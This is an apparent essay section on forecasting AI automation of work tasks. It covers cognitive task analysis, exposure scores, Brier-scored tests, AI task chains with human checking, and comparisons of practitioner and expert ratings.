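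### A fair test against an exposure score

An exposure score is not a probability and doesn't rate hidden steps, so a fair test must use whole tasks and an outcome the score is meant to measure. The 2023 scores rate whether AI could halve the time a task takes. Researchers could therefore choose workplaces that already have an AI system for the task and check after two years whether the time people spend on each case has fallen by half. If it hasn't, the task would count as stalled.

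To turn the exposure score into a probability, they would look at earlier tasks with similar scores and find out what share of them stalled. The comparison should also include people who forecast without interviews. Otherwise CTA might appear to win only because a person had thought about each task for an afternoon. Researchers could randomly assign forecasters to one of three groups:

- One group gets the task statement, the exposure score and any public information.
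- Another also gets a list of subtasks written by a language model.
- The last gets the same public information and the exposure score, with the CTA in place of the model's list.

The language model's list matters because it costs almost nothing to produce. If it improves forecasts as much as the interviews do, the interviews are unnecessary. The people who judge the outcomes should not know the forecasts.

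The table shows how the scoring might work for four invented tasks. Each percentage is the forecast chance of a stall.

| Task | Forecast from exposure score | Forecast with CTA | What happened | Brier score, exposure | Brier score, CTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 80% | Stalled | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| B | 30% | 20% | Did not stall | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| C | 70% | 90% | Stalled | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| D | 30% | 70% | Did not stall | 0.09 | 0.49 |
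| Average | | | | 0.19 | 0.145 |

CTA does better overall but much worse on task D, where the interviews revealed a hidden step and AI took it over anyway, as it did in mathematics tutoring. Four tasks are far too few to rule out luck. If the difference between the two methods' scores had a standard deviation of 0.25 across tasks, it would take about 120 tasks for an average advantage of 0.045 to be about twice its standard error. Tasks from the same occupation tend to stall together, so a real study would need even more.

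No published study appears to have run this test. Duckworth, Graham and Osborne collected AI researchers' ratings of tasks in 2018 for *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, and they listed checking such ratings against real automation as future work. Researchers could get a quicker answer by giving forecasters old CTAs and asking them to predict outcomes that are already known. The forecasters would have to be unaware of those outcomes, which would be hard to arrange for well-known cases such as radiology.

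### Why the order of steps matters

Even a perfect forecast for every step would not show how much time AI saves, because that also depends on the order of the steps. Someone usually has to check AI's work before passing it on, and one check can cover several steps in a row. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) calls such a run of steps an AI chain. In its model, a person checks only the output of the last step.

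A hypothetical task has ten steps that each take six minutes by hand, for a total of one hour. AI can do eight of the steps, and a person needs eight minutes to check each unbroken run of AI steps.

| | Two separate manual steps in the middle | Two manual steps at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken AI runs | 3 | 1 |
| Manual work | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Checking | 24 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Total | 36 minutes | 20 minutes |
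| Time saved | 24 minutes | 40 minutes |

An exposure score that counts the steps AI can do is 80% in both cases.

The example also shows that a very short hidden step can reduce the time saved. Suppose the two manual steps are at the end, but the list omits a one-minute step that only a person can do, halfway through the AI run. That step splits the run in two and adds a second check. The work now takes 61 minutes by hand and 29 with AI, so the saving falls from 40 minutes to 32. If the employer can move the hidden step to the beginning, the saving returns to 40. A lawyer might do this by starting the research only after asking what the client wants, instead of asking halfway through. A CTA should therefore record where each step comes and whether it could come earlier or later.

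The example assumes that AI always succeeds. In Demirer and colleagues' model, each AI step has some chance of failure, and the person has to start the whole chain again if any step fails:

expected time for a chain = time to prompt and check once ÷ probability that every step succeeds

If each step in the example succeeds 95% of the time, all eight succeed about 66% of the time. Expected checking time for the single run rises from 8 minutes to 12, and the saving falls to 36 minutes. If the manual steps came fourth and seventh, the saving would be about 20 minutes. If each step succeeds only 80% of the time, a run of eight is hardly worth attempting. Checking after four steps would be better but save only 9 minutes.

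Finding a hidden step that people do better than AI is not enough to forecast a stall. In Demirer and colleagues' model, that step may still go to AI, because handing it to a person would break up a chain. In one of their examples, AI succeeds at the middle of three steps only 30% of the time. Giving each step to whichever is better at it, person or AI, takes 35.4 units of time, while letting AI attempt all three and repeat the attempt after failures takes 15.6.

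This result assumes the final check catches every failure. That is reasonable for a program that crashes, but less so for a legal memo that convincingly answers the wrong question. If a mistake at a hidden step doesn't show in the finished work, an employer has more reason to keep a person at that step, but may instead automate the step without noticing the damage.

Demirer and colleagues tested the theory by combining the 2023 exposure labels with records of how people use Claude. O\*NET doesn't give the order of tasks, so they had a language model sequence them for each occupation. They also used 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement, whose steps practitioners had listed in sequence. In both datasets, the tasks people gave to AI sat next to each other more often than they would by chance. After the researchers adjusted for the type of work, a task was about 4 to 6 percentage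 points more likely to involve AI if people also used AI for the task just before or after it.

The evidence on whole workflows is mixed. The business processes whose exposed steps were more scattered used AI less, even when the share of exposed steps was the same. Among O\*NET occupations, the researchers found no clear effect. They attribute the difference to the better ordering in the business processes, which is plausible. But they had to match those processes to O\*NET tasks by similarity of wording, and after matching, only 4% of the steps counted as done with AI. All these results are correlations, so they don't show that rearranging a workflow would increase the use of AI.

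### Practitioners and AI researchers as raters

A cheaper alternative to CTA is to ask people directly which tasks AI can do. The answers depend on whom you ask.

Frühwirt and Duckworth (2019), in *Towards better healthcare*, asked 150 healthcare practitioners to rate how far the technology of the day could automate their own work activities, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (completely). They compared these ratings with those of the 156 technologists in Duckworth and colleagues' survey. They fitted a statistical model to each group's ratings to estimate scores for 191 activities. The average score was 2.26 for practitioners and 2.54 for technologists.

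| Activity | Practitioners | Technologists |
|---|---|---|
| Process medical billing information | 2.57 | 3.31 |
| Operate on patients | 2.10 | 3.05 |
| Diagnose dental conditions | 1.97 | 2.91 |
| Develop treatment plans | 2.12 | 1.72 |
| Counsel clients on mental health | 1.75 | 1.38 |

The technologists' score for operating on patients implies that the technology of the late 2010s could have mostly automated surgery. That score is clearly too high, perhaps partly because the model had to extrapolate from the tasks the technologists had rated. The practitioners' scores are so close together that they barely distinguish billing from surgery.

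Practitioners were sometimes less sceptical than the technologists, rating counselling and treatment planning as easier to automate. This doesn't fit the idea that people simply defend their own jobs. Practitioners' ratings of how easy an activity is to automate rose somewhat with how much they wanted it automated (a correlation of 0.29). This could be wishful thinking, or the work that is hardest to automate may also be the work people most enjoy.

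Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, made a larger comparison between 52 AI experts and 1,500 workers from 104 occupations. Both groups rated 844 computer-based tasks on a five-level scale, from AI handling the task alone to continuous human involvement. They agreed on the level for 26.9% of tasks. For 47.5%, workers chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary, and for the remaining quarter they chose less.

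The survey asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed" to do the task effectively, but Shao and colleagues interpret the answers as what workers want. A nurse who chose a high level might have been describing what the task required, what they preferred, or both. The experts also didn't agree closely with one another. Their ratings had a reliability of just over 0.5, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

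Neither study can show which group forecasts better, because the questions in both were about the present and nobody has scored the answers against later events. A CTA avoids part of the problem because practitioners describe what they notice and do rather than rate AI. A forecaster who knows the technology then judges what those descriptions imply about automation.

### Interests and blind spots

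Experts may have a reason to seem irreplaceable. An adjuster who fears losing the job could exaggerate the importance of feeling for damp. The interviewer can guard against this by asking about particular incidents, because a claim such as "I found mould behind the kitchen cupboards in March" is easier to verify than "you need a feel for it". The analyst can then watch whether other adjusters feel for damp, and check old files to see whether doing so ever changed a payment. Recently retired experts have less reason to exaggerate, though their knowledge may be out of date.

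The bias can also go the other way. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may withhold honest answers because they fear for their jobs or worry about surveillance. A worker who suspects the company will use the interview to build a replacement has good reason to leave out the most valuable steps. The forecaster would then miss those steps and predict too few stalls. An independent researcher who promises to keep the answers from employers may learn more than a consultant working for the company.

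AI researchers also have blind spots. In Duckworth and colleagues' analysis, programming and technology design were among the three skills that most protected work from automation. Duckworth and colleagues comment that the experts who took part were relatively safe "or at least strongly misperceive themselves to be". By 2025, the experts in Shao and colleagues' survey put computer programmers among the occupations whose tasks AI could mostly do alone. But the earlier experts were asked about the technology of 2018, and they may have been right about that.

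Practitioners often know little about current AI, and software developers misjudged even its effect on their own speed. A briefing may help with the lack of knowledge. Gao and Huang explained what AI agents could do before asking 20 managers, lawyers and other non-technologists to rate work activities. The full panel of 31 experts then ranked activities by technical feasibility in nearly the same order as the language models did (a correlation of 0.88). This agreement doesn't show that the rankings were accurate, and the models were small open ones from 2024.

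The panel agreed less with the models about how serious mistakes would be. For activities on which the models disagreed among themselves, the managers and lawyers rated the risk at 2.86 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.51 from the models. Gao and Huang believe that people who would have to answer for a failure judge it more severely. If so, they are the people to ask when forecasting whether an employer will let AI act without supervision, even if they exaggerate the risk.

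### Cost and scale

CTA takes far more time than having a language model rate task statements. Sullivan and colleagues needed about 30 hours for one procedure with three surgeons. At that rate, analysing all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O\*NET would take about 564,000 hours, or a year's work for 280 people. A test with 120 tasks would take 3,600 hours, which two people could finish in under a year. CTA is therefore practical for a sample of tasks, or for a few where a lot depends on the answer, but not as a replacement for exposure scores across the economy.

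Large cognitive task analysis studies are possible. *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation* describes one in which 102 anaesthesiologists each handled four simulated emergencies. *Cognitive interviews* (Weinger, Anders and colleagues, 2023) appears to describe the same project, with a 40-minute interview after each emergency. That makes 408 interviews and 272 hours of conversation before any analysis. The interviewers were not clinicians, so a forecaster may not need to hire doctors to interview doctors. But the team had to standardise its questions across several sites, train interviewers to overcome social habits that got in the way of probing, and analyse the transcripts in stages.

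Language models could make interviews much cheaper. According to the London School of Economics (LSE, 2025), sociology PhD students judged AI-led interviews comparable to those of an average human expert limited to the same chat window. But the interviews were about what gives people's lives meaning, which anyone can discuss without reconstructing a split-second decision. *ReqElicitGym (2026)*, which tests how well language models find out what people need from new software, describes the models' interviewing skills as "limited and structurally unbalanced".

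In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) tested an AI agent in simulated companies whose employees were also language models. The agent questioned employees about the contents of a data table, following recommendations from one to the next, and recovered everything in 94.9% of 864 simulations. This shows that an agent can find whoever has the answer. The simulations can't show whether it would get a surgeon to remember a forgotten step, because the researchers had given the simulated employees facts that they could state in words.

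Researchers could test whether a language model can conduct these interviews by having a person and a model interview matched groups of practitioners about the same task, then comparing the steps each interviewer finds with observations of the work. If the model found nearly as many of the observed steps as the person did, researchers could use it for most interviews and reserve human interviewers for the steps on which practitioners disagree.

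### Forecasts that age

A forecast about AI can go out of date within months, and a CTA may take months to complete. The description of the work usually stays accurate longer than the judgment about AI. Adjusters will probably still need to know about hidden damp in 2028, whatever models can do by then. A forecaster can therefore keep the list of steps and revise only the probabilities, for example when a better model comes out or an insurer starts posting sensors to customers. The original forecast must stay on record and count towards the score, or revisions would hide its mistakes.

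Automation can advance in jumps even when AI improves steadily. In one of Demirer and colleagues' examples, a company considers using AI for two steps, one easy for AI and one hard. It uses no AI until a measure of AI quality reaches 0.5, then has AI do the easy step. Nothing else changes until quality reaches about 0.92, when it becomes cheaper to have AI do both steps with a single check. A forecaster who saw no change for years might conclude that the hard step was safe just before AI took it over. Giving probabilities for several dates, such as the end of 2027, 2028 and 2030, makes the forecaster consider when such a jump might come.

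A published CTA can also help developers automate the steps it describes, as the tutoring guide did. *BC Protocol (2026)* draws on expert interview methods, including the CDM, to produce written reasoning for training language models. If a developer trained a system on a published account of how adjusters spot a false story about a leak, the system might learn to do this step, making the forecast that people would still do it wrong. Researchers could prevent this by publishing the probabilities at the start and the list of steps only after the forecast date has passed.
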